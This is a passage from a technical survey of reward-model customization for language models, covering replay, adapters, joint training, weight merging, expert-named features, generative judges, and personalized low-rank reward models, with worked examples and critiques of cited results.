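Anyone trying the method needs to know whether μ multiplies the sum or the average of the imitation loss over tokens. Cheng and colleagues write the loss as a sum, but training code often uses an average. If the prompt and response have 250 tokens with a loss of 1.0 each, then at μ = 0.1 the imitation loss contributes 25 if the code sums and 0.1 if it averages, while the ranking loss on a tied pair is 0.69. The instructions in *Learning Customized Human Preferences* include a setting for μ but don't specify which version it applies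 to. The tiny effect of μ = 0.1 on domain accuracy suggests an average, since a term 36 times as large as the ranking loss would probably have had a larger effect. The safest approach is to log the two losses separately during the first few updates and choose μ based on their sizes.

### Replay and low-rank adapters

Replay means mixing general pairs into the customized fine-tuning stage. A developer with 2,000 domain pairs might add 500 general ones, so that one pair in five is general. This addresses the cause of forgetting, because the loss again includes the preferences the developer wants to keep. The added pairs can be public ones, along with safety pairs written for the domain, and don't have to come from the reward model's original training data.

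When replay uses the ordinary ranking loss, pairs with wide margins contribute almost nothing to an update. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pair's contribution is 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and about 10⁻¹⁶ at a margin of 37. Replay would therefore do almost nothing to stop a safety margin from shrinking from 37 to 3, but it would resist further shrinking as the pair approached a tie. It should prevent many wrong rankings on pairs like the replayed ones but leave their margins small.

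Preserving the margins themselves takes a different loss. Puri and Prakash suggest penalizing margins that fall below a floor, as a way to find out whether shrinkage has to come before reversal. One possible version adds this term for each replayed safety pair:

λ × max(0, f − margin)²

Here f is the floor and λ is the weight of the penalty. A pair whose margin is above its floor adds no penalty. The floor could be a fraction of the pair's margin in the original model, which a developer can calculate once before training. Puri and Prakash did not test the idea.

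Most evidence that replay works comes from outside language reward models. Franzone and colleagues' legal results suggest that general pairs need not conflict with domain pairs, at least when both reward faithfulness to a source. These results don't show how many general preferences the model keeps after customization.

The most direct comparison of replay with low-rank adapters is from robotics. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) started with reward models trained to score a robot's movements on a basic task, then customized them with 20 to 400 comparisons that favored a particular style. In one simulation, a robot arm that could close a drawer had to learn to do it from the right side. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 comparisons, the reward model gave high scores only to a narrow range of movements. The robot learned to avoid the left side, but it could earn reward by pushing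 the table instead of closing the drawer. The paper calls this catastrophic reward forgetting.

Their remedy, FLoRA, freezes the original reward model and trains a rank-16 adapter. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with "co-training", which is replay of the original comparisons, on six simulated tasks with two amounts of data each. They measured performance on the original task and on the new style separately, averaging five runs:

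- On the original task, the adapter did better than ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons, and replay did better in 11.
- The adapter did better than replay on the original task in 11 of the 12.
- Replay matched the new style better than the adapter in seven of the 12.

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but they are consistent with the reasonable expectation that the adapter retains more and replay leaves more freedom to adapt. The gap was larger on a real four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person and was then trained to keep to one side. The robot completed the original task in 65% of 20 trials after adapter training and in 10% after ordinary fine-tuning.

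These reward models are small networks with three hidden layers of 256 units, and most of the comparisons came from a formula rather than from people. The politeness experiment, which uses language, is a better test. The adapter produced about half as many wrong rankings there as training all the weights did, but that is still far too many for medical or legal use. Each figure comes from one run. The adapter's low rank didn't prevent the scores from moving closer together, perhaps because shifting every hidden state in a similar direction is a simple change that a small adapter can make.

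### Training on several preference sets at once

A developer who has both general and domain pairs can also train on them together instead of in stages. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, developed a method for this called MORE. Its loss is a weighted sum of the ranking losses on K preference sets:

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_K L_K

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If a developer just mixes the data together, each set's weight is its share of the pairs. In a mixture of 2,000 domain pairs and 91,000 general ones, the domain set would get about 2% of the weight. MORE instead chooses new weights for every batch. It calculates the direction in which each set would change the scoring layer, then finds the weights that make the combined change as small as possible. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel and shared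 ones remain, so training emphasizes preferences that the sets have in common.

Zeng and colleagues trained language reward models on five preference sets and measured their calibration as well as their accuracy. A reward model is well calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts an 80% chance that one response wins, that response does win about 80% of the time. To measure this, they sorted the test pairs into ten bins by the model's confidence in its own choice. They then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of pairs:

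calibration error = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a fifth of the pairs fall in a bin where the model is 90% confident but only 75% accurate, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the error. On the Helpful and Harmless test pairs, MORE reduced calibration error by 38% to 50% with almost no change in accuracy:

| Base model | Accuracy, simple mixing | Accuracy, MORE | Calibration error, simple mixing | Calibration error, MORE |
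|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.79% | 64.32% | 0.0177 | 0.0109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 66.61% | 65.87% | 0.0145 | 0.0078 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 72.40% | 72.32% | 0.0284 | 0.0143 |

Better calibration in the reward model seemed to improve the language model trained with it. Zeng and colleagues had Alpaca write four responses to each prompt and trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. With the LLaMA2-7B reward models, GPT-4 preferred the result of MORE in 45% of comparisons and the result of simple mixing in 32%, with the rest ties. The shrinking safety margins can also reflect better calibration, provided that the ranking is still right, because a margin of 37 implies near-certainty that is not justified for any reward model.

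This experiment doesn't test customization, because Zeng and colleagues trained on all five sets together to capture their shared preferences. They expect their models to be easy to fine-tune for particular preferences later but give no results for this. A fiction magazine needs the preferences that set it apart, and MORE may weaken those. Joint training also averages contradictory labels, just as pooling averages annotators who disagree. Naming the magazine in the prompt of every domain pair would let the model tell the two sets apart. For now, MORE looks more useful for building a general reward model in stage two than for customizing one in stage three.

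### Protecting safety without relying on one model

None of the works cited here tests whether additional general data, the imitation loss, replay or joint training would prevent the damage seen in the politeness experiment. The only remedy tested was training an adapter instead of all the weights, and it wasn't enough. Merging the weights of a general and a customized reward model is another possible remedy, but it belongs with the methods for domains that have little data.

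Until such tests exist, a developer can run the general reward model alongside the customized one. If the customization is an adapter, the same hardware can score each draft with the adapter on and again with it off. The system would first drop any draft that the general model scores far below the others for the same prompt, then pick the remaining draft that the customized model scores highest. It shouldn't use one cutoff for all prompts, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

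This arrangement preserves the general model's safety preferences because its weights never change, but it doubles the compute needed for scoring. It can also reject responses that suit the domain. A general model may give low scores to both a frightening villain and a real threat, so a fiction magazine would need a filter trained more specifically on dangerous content. In reinforcement learning, where every response needs a score, the developer could subtract a fixed penalty from the scores of responses that fail the filter.

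### Measuring the damage and deciding when to stop

The following procedure assumes a trained general reward model and a few thousand preference pairs from the domain. The numerical limits are starting points, and a medical service should set stricter ones than a humor magazine.

1. **Decide what may change.** Divide the general test pairs into those that must keep their ranking and those that the domain may reverse. A fiction magazine, for example, would let frightening scenes win but not working bomb instructions. Without this division, a drop in harmlessness could be either damage or success.

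2. **Write safety pairs for the domain.** Aim for at least 300 pairs on the domain's own subject and another 300 on other subjects, each with a sound response and a plausible but harmful one. Match most pairs for length and hedging. In the rest, give the harmful response the style that the domain prefers and the sound response a plain one, because a customized model is most likely to fail there. If a model gets all 300 pairs in a set right, its true error rate on similar pairs is probably below 1%.

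3. **Record the starting point.** For each set, note the original model's accuracy, its average margin and the standard deviation of the margins. Include at least one general test set that resembles neither the domain pairs nor the replayed ones. If the original model already fails many safety pairs, choose another model.

4. **Start with cautious settings.** Use an adapter, a low learning rate and some replay of general and safety pairs, and leave the centering penalty off. Keep the test pairs, and any close variants of them, out of the replayed data.

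5. **Save and test often.** In a run of about 60 updates, test every five. Ten updates were enough to remove more than three quarters of the Llama model's average safety margin in the harmful medical run. Divide the average margin by its standard deviation at every test, since rescaling the scores doesn't affect this ratio. The original Llama and Qwen models both had a ratio of 2.8. If the margins roughly follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2.3 corresponds to about 1% wrong rankings.

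6. **Stop when safety fails or the domain stops improving.** End the run if more than 1% of the must-keep safety pairs change order or if the ratio falls below 2.3 at two tests in a row. Otherwise, stop when domain accuracy has not improved for several tests. Of the saved versions that meet the safety limits, keep the one with the best domain accuracy, even if a later version scores higher on the domain alone.

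7. **Change one thing if no version passes.** Look at the failed pairs first. If the harmful responses are longer or more polite, the domain data probably contains the same pattern, and balancing it may help more than any change to the loss. Then try more safety pairs in the replay, followed by a margin floor. If these fail too, use the general model as a filter or go back to prompting.

8. **Check the drafts that the model selects.** Have the policy model write several responses to ordinary domain requests and to requests for dangerous help, and let the customized model choose. Best-of-N sampling searches for high scores, so it can find a harmful response that the model overrates even when the test pairs look fine. Someone who knows the domain should read the choices where the general and customized models disagree most.

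## Building a domain reward model with few or no preference pairs

Training in stages and testing for damage both assume that the developer has a few thousand preference pairs from the domain. A small clinic or a specialist magazine may have a few hundred, or none. The developer can then take domain knowledge from a language model that already has it, train the reward model only to weigh qualities that experts have named, or get more training out of each labeled pair. Each approach still needs some labeled pairs for testing.

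### Merging with a domain language model

Language models specialized in a field are easier to find than preference pairs, because they learn from example answers instead of comparisons. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, combined such models with a general reward model by averaging their weights. Both models must come from the same pretrained model, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The merged weight is

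θ = λ θ_domain + (1 − λ) θ_reward

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the domain model's share. Suppose a weight is 0.40 in the domain model and 0.20 in the reward model. At λ = 0.35, the merged weight is 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.27.

If that weight was 0.10 in the shared base model, domain training added 0.30 and reward training added 0.10. The merged weight equals the base weight plus 35% of the domain change and 65% of the reward change, so merging shrinks both changes. If the two models had different bases, the two weights could have unrelated functions, and their average would be meaningless.

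For tokens that both models have, the same formula merges the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. A token that only one model has keeps its original embedding. The scoring layer comes unchanged from the reward model because the domain model has none. The merge itself requires no training.

Lin and colleagues trained a LLaMA-2 7B reward model on UltraFeedback, a general dataset with preferences from GPT-4. The loss printed in their paper applies the sigmoid to each score before subtracting, which leaves the logarithm undefined whenever the rejected response scores higher. This is probably a misprint, and anyone repeating the work should use the standard ranking loss, which subtracts the scores before applying the sigmoid.

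They merged this reward model with two mathematics models, MetaMath-7B and MAmmoTH-7B, and with a code model of their own, all at λ = 0.35. For comparison, they fine-tuned the reward model on a small set of math pairs from Auto-J Eval, another test of judges:

| Test | Original | With MetaMath | With MAmmoTH | With code model | Fine-tuned on math pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, math | 68.2% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 71.8% | 68.7% |
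| RewardBench, code | 78.9% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 84.3% | 79.1% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 47.6% | 44.5% | 44.7% | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| RewardBench, safety | 44.6% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| GSM8K, best of 16 | 35.3% | 40.7% | 40.5% | | 35.2% |

The GSM8K row is the most useful for a developer. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote 16 solutions to each grade-school math problem, and the reward model picked one. Merging with MetaMath raised the share of correct picks by 5.4 points. The 17-point gain on RewardBench's math pairs may partly reflect style, because the correct solution in each pair is a reference answer and the wrong one comes from GPT-4. A merged model could score higher there by favoring GPT-4's style less. The GSM8K gain could not have come from this, because the same model wrote all 16 solutions.

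The code model didn't help on MBPP, the equivalent programming test, where accuracy stayed at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues point out that even perfect selection could have added little. They generated the programs at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the math solutions, so the programs were probably very similar.

The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than it looks. The Auto-J math set appears to have only 32 pairs, judging by the published accuracies. At eight pairs per update, one pass is four updates, and the learning rate was 0.000001, so the training could hardly have changed the model's judgments elsewhere. The result suggests that a few dozen pairs are better used for choosing λ than for brief training, but several hundred might reverse that.

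### What merging costs elsewhere

Lin and colleagues report no significant degradation outside reasoning, but scores fell in all three merges by two to three points on Chat-Hard and about one point on Safety. Chat-Hard consists of pairs in which the better answer is hard to identify, including some written to mislead judges. Any one of the drops could be chance, but they all go in the same direction, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge them in the appendix. In a further test with a Mistral reward model, merging raised the RewardBench math score from 55.0% to 85.0% and improved Chat-Hard but lowered Safety again.

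The original LLaMA-2 reward model was also a poor test case for this question. It ranked fewer than half of the Chat-Hard and safety pairs correctly, so merging had few such preferences to erase. Merging could do much more damage to a strong general reward model, so a developer who starts with one should run the domain safety tests described earlier at every value of λ.

Recent evidence suggests that merging may not undo damage from fine-tuning. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, trained a small vision-language model to score generated images, which made it worse at counting objects and judging their positions. They then averaged its weights with those of the base model. No mixture predicted preferences better than the fine-tuned model. Visual reasoning didn't recover in proportion to the base model's share, and it was especially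 poor when the fine-tuned model's share was small. These are image models, but the result is reason enough to test a merged model instead of assuming that it combines the strengths of both.

### Does taste transfer, or only knowledge?

Merging suits mathematics and code because nearly everyone prefers a correct solution. The general reward model already favors correctness and mainly lacks the ability to recognize it, which the domain model can supply. A fiction editor who likes frightening villains has a different standard, and adding knowledge of fiction to a general reward model would not by itself make it score stories by that standard.

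Even in Lin and colleagues' results, merging seems to have transferred some general reasoning. Merging with MetaMath raised the reward model's code score on RewardBench more than merging with the code model did. On the Auto-J code pairs, however, the code model helped more, by two points.

In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried a transfer in the other direction, merging a text reward model into a vision-language model so that it could judge answers about images. On VL-RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%, the text reward model alone got 38.9% and the vision model 42.9%. Plain averaging of the two got 51.0%. The best method got 59.7%. It drops some of each model's changes from the base, rescales the rest, and adds both sets to the base with a weight that need not be a half. The same merged model got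 only 44.5% without the images, so it was using them.

Preferences learned from text can therefore carry over to a new kind of input, but the merged model did better than random guessing only where one answer was more clearly wrong. It scored 61.7% on pairs about invented details and 61.0% on reasoning, compared with 49.2% on general instructions.

Model weights carry values as well as skills. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and needed about 100,000 preference pairs to bring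 the two families' scores for such words close together. They didn't test merging, but a domain language model could likewise bring its own values into a merge, and the developer would have little control over which ones.

A domain model learns what writing in its domain usually looks like, and typical writing isn't always good. A model trained on published stories has seen few of the stories that editors rejected. A direct test would be to merge such a model with a general reward model and evaluate the merged model on stories matched for correctness and length, like those in *Beyond Correctness*. None of the merging studies cited here did this.

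### Choosing the merge settings

Lin and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.2 and 0.5, because accuracy falls at higher values. A developer can try 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 on a few hundred validation pairs, but a difference of two or three points between neighboring values is weak evidence that one is better. *UMM-RM* (2025) instead learns its merging weights from 1,000 preference pairs while keeping everything else fixed. It combines several parts of a single reward model to make the model harder to exploit.

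A reward model can be merged with several domain models at once. Lin and colleagues got 85.2% on math and 83.0% on code with shares of 0.2 for MAmmoTH, 0.2 for the code model and 0.6 for the reward model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cautious procedure called a greedy soup, which adds a model only if doing so improves accuracy on held-out data. *MergeBench* (2025), a comparison of eight merging methods for language models, found that merging tends to work better with stronger base models but still falls short of training on all the domains together, so it is a second choice where training data exists.

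### Borrowing labels from elsewhere

Some methods train on labels from outside the domain. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses preference pairs from one domain and unlabeled text from another. One part of the loss trains the model to rank the labeled pairs, and another makes its internal representations of the two domains hard to tell apart, so that the ranking carries over. This suits moving from English to a language with little data, where people presumably want much the same things. The method can't detect that preferences differ in the new domain, because it uses no labels from that domain.

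Su and colleagues made preference pairs out of existing test questions. Each pair has one image and two prompts, only one of which describes the image correctly. Mixing these pairs into a reward model's training improved both its visual reasoning and its preference accuracy. Using that model to select images raised scores on a test of complex prompts by an average of 4.0%. A law firm could likewise pair one answer with two similar questions, only one of which it addresses. That might teach a reward model to notice irrelevant answers, but not to predict which of two relevant answers a lawyer would prefer.

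### Features named by experts

If experts can say what makes a response good, the reward model only has to learn how much each quality matters. In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) tested this on summaries of product reviews for online shoppers. They chose seven features after several discussions with experts from an e-commerce platform. Given the reviews and a summary, Mistral-7B, a general language model, scored the summary from 0 to 5 on each feature. A small neural network then combined the seven scores into one reward.

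The network learned from OpinPref, a set of 940 pairs of summaries with human preferences. The table gives the average feature scores in those pairs:

| Feature | What a high score means | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | Includes every product aspect that reviewers discuss | 3.69 | 2.84 |
| Opinion faithfulness | Reports the reviewers' opinions correctly | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| Opinion coverage | Includes all of the opinions | 3.92 | 3.22 |
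| Conciseness | Is complete, with nothing to cut | 4.05 | 3.44 |
| Relevance | Stays on the product | 4.10 | 3.10 |
| Hallucination | Contains nothing invented | 3.99 | 2.79 |
| Language correctness | Has no grammatical errors | 4.50 | 3.32 |

The preference pairs teach the model how much weight to give each feature, as a simplified version with two features and a weighted sum shows. Summary A scores 5 for hallucination and 3 for aspect coverage, while summary B scores 3 and 5, so a plain average ties them. If experts keep choosing summaries like A, the ranking loss raises the weight on hallucination. With weights of 0.6 for hallucination and 0.3 for aspect coverage, A gets 3.9 and B gets 3.3, a margin of 0.6. The loss printed in the paper swaps the two scores, so it would train the network to prefer B.

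Few pairs are enough because the network has only seven inputs and Mistral-7B's weights never change. Because those weights are fixed, the general model can't forget anything. A developer can also see what the reward depends on. Nath and colleagues raised and lowered each feature slightly and measured the effect on the reward. Hallucination had the most influence, which matches the reasons annotators gave for rejecting summaries.

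They then used the reward to train BART-Large, a small summarizing model, and compared it with versions trained in other ways. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording follows a reference summary, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training | Amazon | Flipkart | Oposum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 18.07 | 22.56 | 20.35 |
| Plain average of the seven features as reward | 18.81 | 22.74 | 21.74 |
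| Learned reward from 940 pairs | 19.23 | 23.30 | 22.02 |
| DPO on the same 940 pairs | 15.03 | 18.62 | 18.55 |

These are three of the six revised benchmarks on which Nath and colleagues base their conclusions. Across all six, the learned reward beat training on examples alone by a mean of 1.1 points. The plain average, which needs no preference pairs, achieved about 60% of that gain. A developer with no pairs could therefore start with expert-named features and equal weights.

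The learned weights made the clearest difference on hallucination, the feature that mattered most. On the original Amazon benchmark, summaries from the learned reward averaged 4.07 on this feature, compared with 3.09 for those from the plain average. Scores on the other three features that Nath and colleagues report for this benchmark were almost the same. Mistral-7B produced both these scores and the ones used in the reward, so this is not an independent check. Human judges preferred the new system's summaries to those of the best earlier system 68% of the time, but much of that advantage probably came from better example summaries.

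Nath and colleagues say their method needs 21 times less preference data, comparing their 940 pairs with the roughly 20,000 in the smallest public preference dataset, which covers a different task. They didn't train an ordinary scalar reward model on the 940 pairs, which would have been the most direct comparison. DPO did badly with those pairs, but it also wrote much longer summaries, averaging 138.5 words on Amazon compared with 81.6.

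The pairs have limits too. Three language-processing researchers who had studied opinion summarization labeled them, rather than shoppers. The annotators agreed fairly well (kappa 0.63). Chosen summaries averaged 85 words and rejected ones 67, so length alone may predict many of the labels. Nath and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra details in longer summaries. They evaluated the reward through the summaries it produced and did not test its preference accuracy on held-out pairs.

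This approach fails when people can't name the quality that decides their preference, or when the scoring model can't detect it. Law looks promising, since Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria capture most of the predictable preference there. Such criteria capture much less of what earns a story upvotes, and reweighting them can't capture the rest. Scoring is also slow, because each draft needs a separate prompt for every feature. Nath and colleagues avoided this during training by scoring a fixed set of summaries in advance, so the policy model never got feedback on its own new drafts.

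Software can also propose features. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) derives lists of errors from a model's reasoning and gives them to a judge. Policy models trained with this judge did better than those trained with the same kind of judge without a list. Deriving the lists this way could save experts time, but they should still check whether the listed errors matter to them.

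### Getting more from each labeled pair

A preference label records only which response won. A generative reward model can also learn from reasons, and it can write those itself. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, used this to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs:

1. They fine-tuned the model on questions with step-by-step reasoning.
2. For each labeled pair, the model wrote several judgments without seeing the label. Different prompts and random settings produced different arguments.
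3. They marked each judgment as right or wrong by comparing its verdict with the label, and as strong or weak by how confidently the model had written it.
4. They matched every right judgment with every wrong one. Two right and three wrong judgments make six training pairs.
5. They trained the model to favor the right judgments with a weighted version of DPO.

The measure of confidence is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words it writes. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Zhao and colleagues convert it into a confidence score:

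confidence = e^(−perplexity / τ)

The constant τ needs to be chosen carefully because perplexity is never below 1. With τ = 1, no judgment could score above 0.37, so none would reach the threshold of 0.5 used in the worked example.

A correct judgment gets a level of 2 if it is strong and 1 if it is weak, and a wrong judgment gets −2 if it is strong and −1 if it is weak. The weight of a pair is log(1 + e^(α × difference in levels)). With α = 1, a pair with two strong judgments gets a weight of 4.0, and a pair with two weak ones gets 2.1. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which the model's correct and wrong judgments are both strong.

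All six pairs come from only one human judgment, so if that label is wrong, all six train the model to argue for the wrong answer, and the weighting can make this worse. If the sampled judgments are all right or all wrong, no pairs can be formed and the label adds no training data. A domain with preferences that the model never predicts would lose its most informative labels this way.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on medical questions from iCliniq, an online consultation service. They kept 3,500 entries, mainly from one specialty or disease area, and set aside 500 for testing. GFRIEND reached 83.0%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-4o, 80.0% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 68.0% for a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs. With 500 test pairs, a two-point lead could be chance, and current general models would probably do better than GPT-4o. Removing parts of the method gave these results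 in a separate comparison:

| Version | Accuracy on medical pairs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 51.6% |
| Scalar reward model | 68.5% |
| GFRIEND with ordinary DPO | 66.2% |
| GFRIEND without sampled judgments | 67.9% |
| Complete GFRIEND | 83.9% |

It is surprising that the complete method gains 15 points when neither partial version beats the scalar model. The weights only change how much each pair counts, yet adding them raised accuracy by almost 18 points. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

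The scalar baseline also looks weak. Trained on 3,000 general pairs, it scored 61.2% on RewardBench and below 50% on two other general tests. Ahrabian and colleagues got 83.2% on RewardBench from a scalar model with a similar base and about 7,000 pairs. A better-trained scalar model might have closed much of the gap on the medical pairs.

Zhao and colleagues don't explain who judged the medical answers or where the rejected ones came from. If the accepted answers were doctors' replies and the rejected ones came from a language model, GFRIEND may have learned to recognize doctors' writing. The legal experiments by Huang and colleagues are another reason for caution, since generative training on 6,000 pairs barely helped one model and hurt another.

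Starting from a generative model that already has broad preference training may be safer. *GRAM* needed only 3,000 summarization pairs to reach 75.6%, about as good as a reward model trained on all 92,000. *JudgePanel* (2026) proposes using only 200 to 500 human-labeled examples. It generates a panel discussion for each example and trains a low-rank adapter on the discussions, so that the judge keeps most of its general ability.

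### Choosing among them

| | Merging | Expert-named features | Few-shot generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled pairs | A few hundred to choose λ and test | None with equal weights, about 1,000 to learn them | 3,000 in the main experiments |
| Other needs | A reward model and a domain model from the same base | Experts who can name the qualities, and a model that can score them | A base model that sometimes judges correctly, and computing time for sampling |
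| Training | None | A small network | A language model or an adapter |
| Cost per draft | One pass through a scalar model | One prompt per feature | A written judgment |
| Best evidence | Math and code | Summaries of product reviews | One medical dataset |
| Likely failure | The domain's standard differs from the general one | The deciding quality has no name | Labels are wrong, or the model never guesses the preference |

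A strong general model with a good prompt is the baseline to beat, since it also needs no training pairs. Where privacy or cost rules it out, merging is the quickest experiment if a suitable domain model exists. Merging makes most sense for domains with right and wrong answers, such as tax advice, and a tax adviser could try it in a day. A magazine would do better to ask its editors for features, use them to score a few hundred past decisions, and read the cases where the features favor a story the editors turned down. If the editors can explain those cases, they have found a missing feature. Otherwise, the magazine needs more examples, and once it has some, it could try a few-shot generative judge.

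A merged reward model's score could also be an input to the small network, alongside the features that experts named. The 940 pairs in OpinPref were enough to weigh seven inputs, so adding an eighth should not require many more pairs.

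## Fitting a reward model to one person from a few comparisons

The small network that scored product-review summaries weighed seven qualities the same way for every shopper. Giving each person a separate set of weights turns this design into a personalized reward model. A developer can estimate those few weights from ten or twenty comparisons, about as many as most people are willing to make. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to perform as well as one built from shared parts.

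A developer can also learn a few reward components from many people's comparisons without anyone naming the qualities, provided that the data records who made each comparison. The developer then estimates only the weights on those components for each new person.

### Shared components and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, gave this idea a simple form. (The name is short for low-rank reward modeling, and the method is separate from the LoRA adapter.) In the notation of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the score that person u would give a response is

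r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

x is the prompt and y is the response. A language model turns them into e(x, y), a list of d numbers, usually the final hidden state at the last token. V is a table with d rows and K columns. Each column works like the scoring layer of an ordinary reward model, so multiplying e(x, y) by V gives K component scores. w_u is the list of person u's K weights, one for each component. The raised T means that e(x, y) is written as a row so that it can be multiplied by V.

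Everyone shares V and the language model. With 4,096 numbers in the hidden state and eight components, V has 32,768 entries, and each new person requires only eight additional numbers.

### Why the weights are easy to fit

Suppose V is already trained and a new person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻. Subtracting the component scores of one from those of the other gives a list of K differences:

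z = Vᵀ (e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻))

The reward margin is w_u · z, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts this choice with probability σ(w_u · z). V and the language model stay fixed, so z is a list of known numbers and w_u is the only unknown. Fitting w_u is therefore logistic regression, which predicts a two-way choice from a weighted sum of known numbers. Its loss is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

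Learning V and everyone's weights together is harder because the two are multiplied together, so doubling V and halving every weight, for instance, leaves all scores unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the random starting point. They made training more stable by starting from a rough factorization of the table of who preferred what and by penalizing large weights.

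Here is an example with two components. A person's current weights are (1.0, −0.5), and response A scores higher than response B by 0.8 on the first component and 0.4 on the second. The margin is 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the model predicts that the person will choose A with probability σ(0.6) = 0.65. The person chooses B. One update with a step size of 1 subtracts the mistaken probability times the differences:

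new weights = (1.0, −0.5) − 0.65 × (0.8, 0.4) = (0.48, −0.76)

The margin drops to 0.08 and the predicted preference for A to 0.52. Had the person chosen A, the update would have added 0.35 × (0.8, 0.4), a little over half as large a change, because the update is smaller when the model gave the person's choice a higher probability.

One answer isn't enough to determine which component put the person off A, so the fit lowers both weights in proportion to how much A and B differ on each. Continuing to fit this answer alone would also make the weights grow without limit in magnitude, because larger weights keep raising the predicted probability of choosing B. This is another reason to penalize large weights, especially with few answers.

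LoRe would not allow the weight of −0.5, because its weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. To represent a person who dislikes what one component rewards, it needs a second component that rewards the opposite. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated people with opposing tastes. With one component, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, about the same as guessing, while a model with unrestricted weights predicted 89.0%. With two components, LoRe predicted 88.8%.

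### The people in the data

In PRISM, 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated responses in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, often on subjects that involve values. Community Alignment is larger, with 15,000 participants in five countries, some of whom made hundreds of comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 people from its English data, with a median of 225 pairs per person. Several studies also use a set of Reddit summaries because a few dozen annotators each compared thousands of them.

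PersonalLLM uses simulated users instead of human raters. It contains 10,402 prompts, eight responses to each, and scores for every response from ten reward models. To simulate a user, a researcher draws a random weight for each reward model, with the weights adding up to 1, and assumes the user prefers whichever response has the higher weighted score. A setting called α controls how varied the users are. When α is 0.001, nearly every user follows a single reward model, while at 0.1 more of them blend several.

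These simulated users combine shared scores with personal weights, just as LoRe assumes real people do. The pairs are also easy, because each one compares a user's favorite of the eight responses with their least favorite. Accuracy above 90% on PersonalLLM therefore shows that a method works when its assumptions hold, but provides little evidence about whether they hold for real people.

### LoRe and a formatting error

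Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled reward model that used the same features, taken from a Skywork reward model, and with two earlier personalized methods, VPL and PAL. VPL encodes a person's comparisons as a hidden profile, and PAL represents each person by an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it. On PRISM, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of new people's choices after an average of about four comparisons each, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model, 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for VPL.

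The reported ten-point gain from four answers has not held up. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so brackets and quotation marks identified every rejected response. The code reached about 98% accuracy with the error and about 59% without it, no better than the reward model it started from. Bose and colleagues told them privately that the error had affected the published figures. It is unclear how much the error added to the 71.0% or whether it also affected the results on other datasets.

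Others have since run LoRe themselves. Lee and colleagues used a small Qwen model and trained all of its weights, while Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, used fixed features from a newer Skywork model. The table gives accuracy for new people, first with the pooled model and then with LoRe:

| Test | Original study | Rerun with Qwen3-0.6B | Rerun with Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
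| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 86.4% → 93.3% | 90.5% → 88.6% | |
| PersonalLLM, most similar users | 93.1% → 96.1% | 94.6% → 92.5% | 89.0% → 94.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 64.3% → 66.7% | 60.4% → 61.0% | 65.2% → 67.7% |
| PRISM | 61.0% → 71.0% | 60.2% → 59.7% | |

New people contributed nine comparisons in PersonalLLM and 50 for the Reddit summaries. LoRe has a small but consistent lead on the summaries. On PRISM, the only test here with a broad range of people and topics, its lead disappears in the rerun.

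### Choosing which questions to ask

The method of Shenfeld and colleagues, PReF, has the same structure as LoRe but lets weights be negative. It also chooses the comparisons that it shows to a new person. After each answer, it updates a running total of what the answers so far have revealed:

H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ + βI

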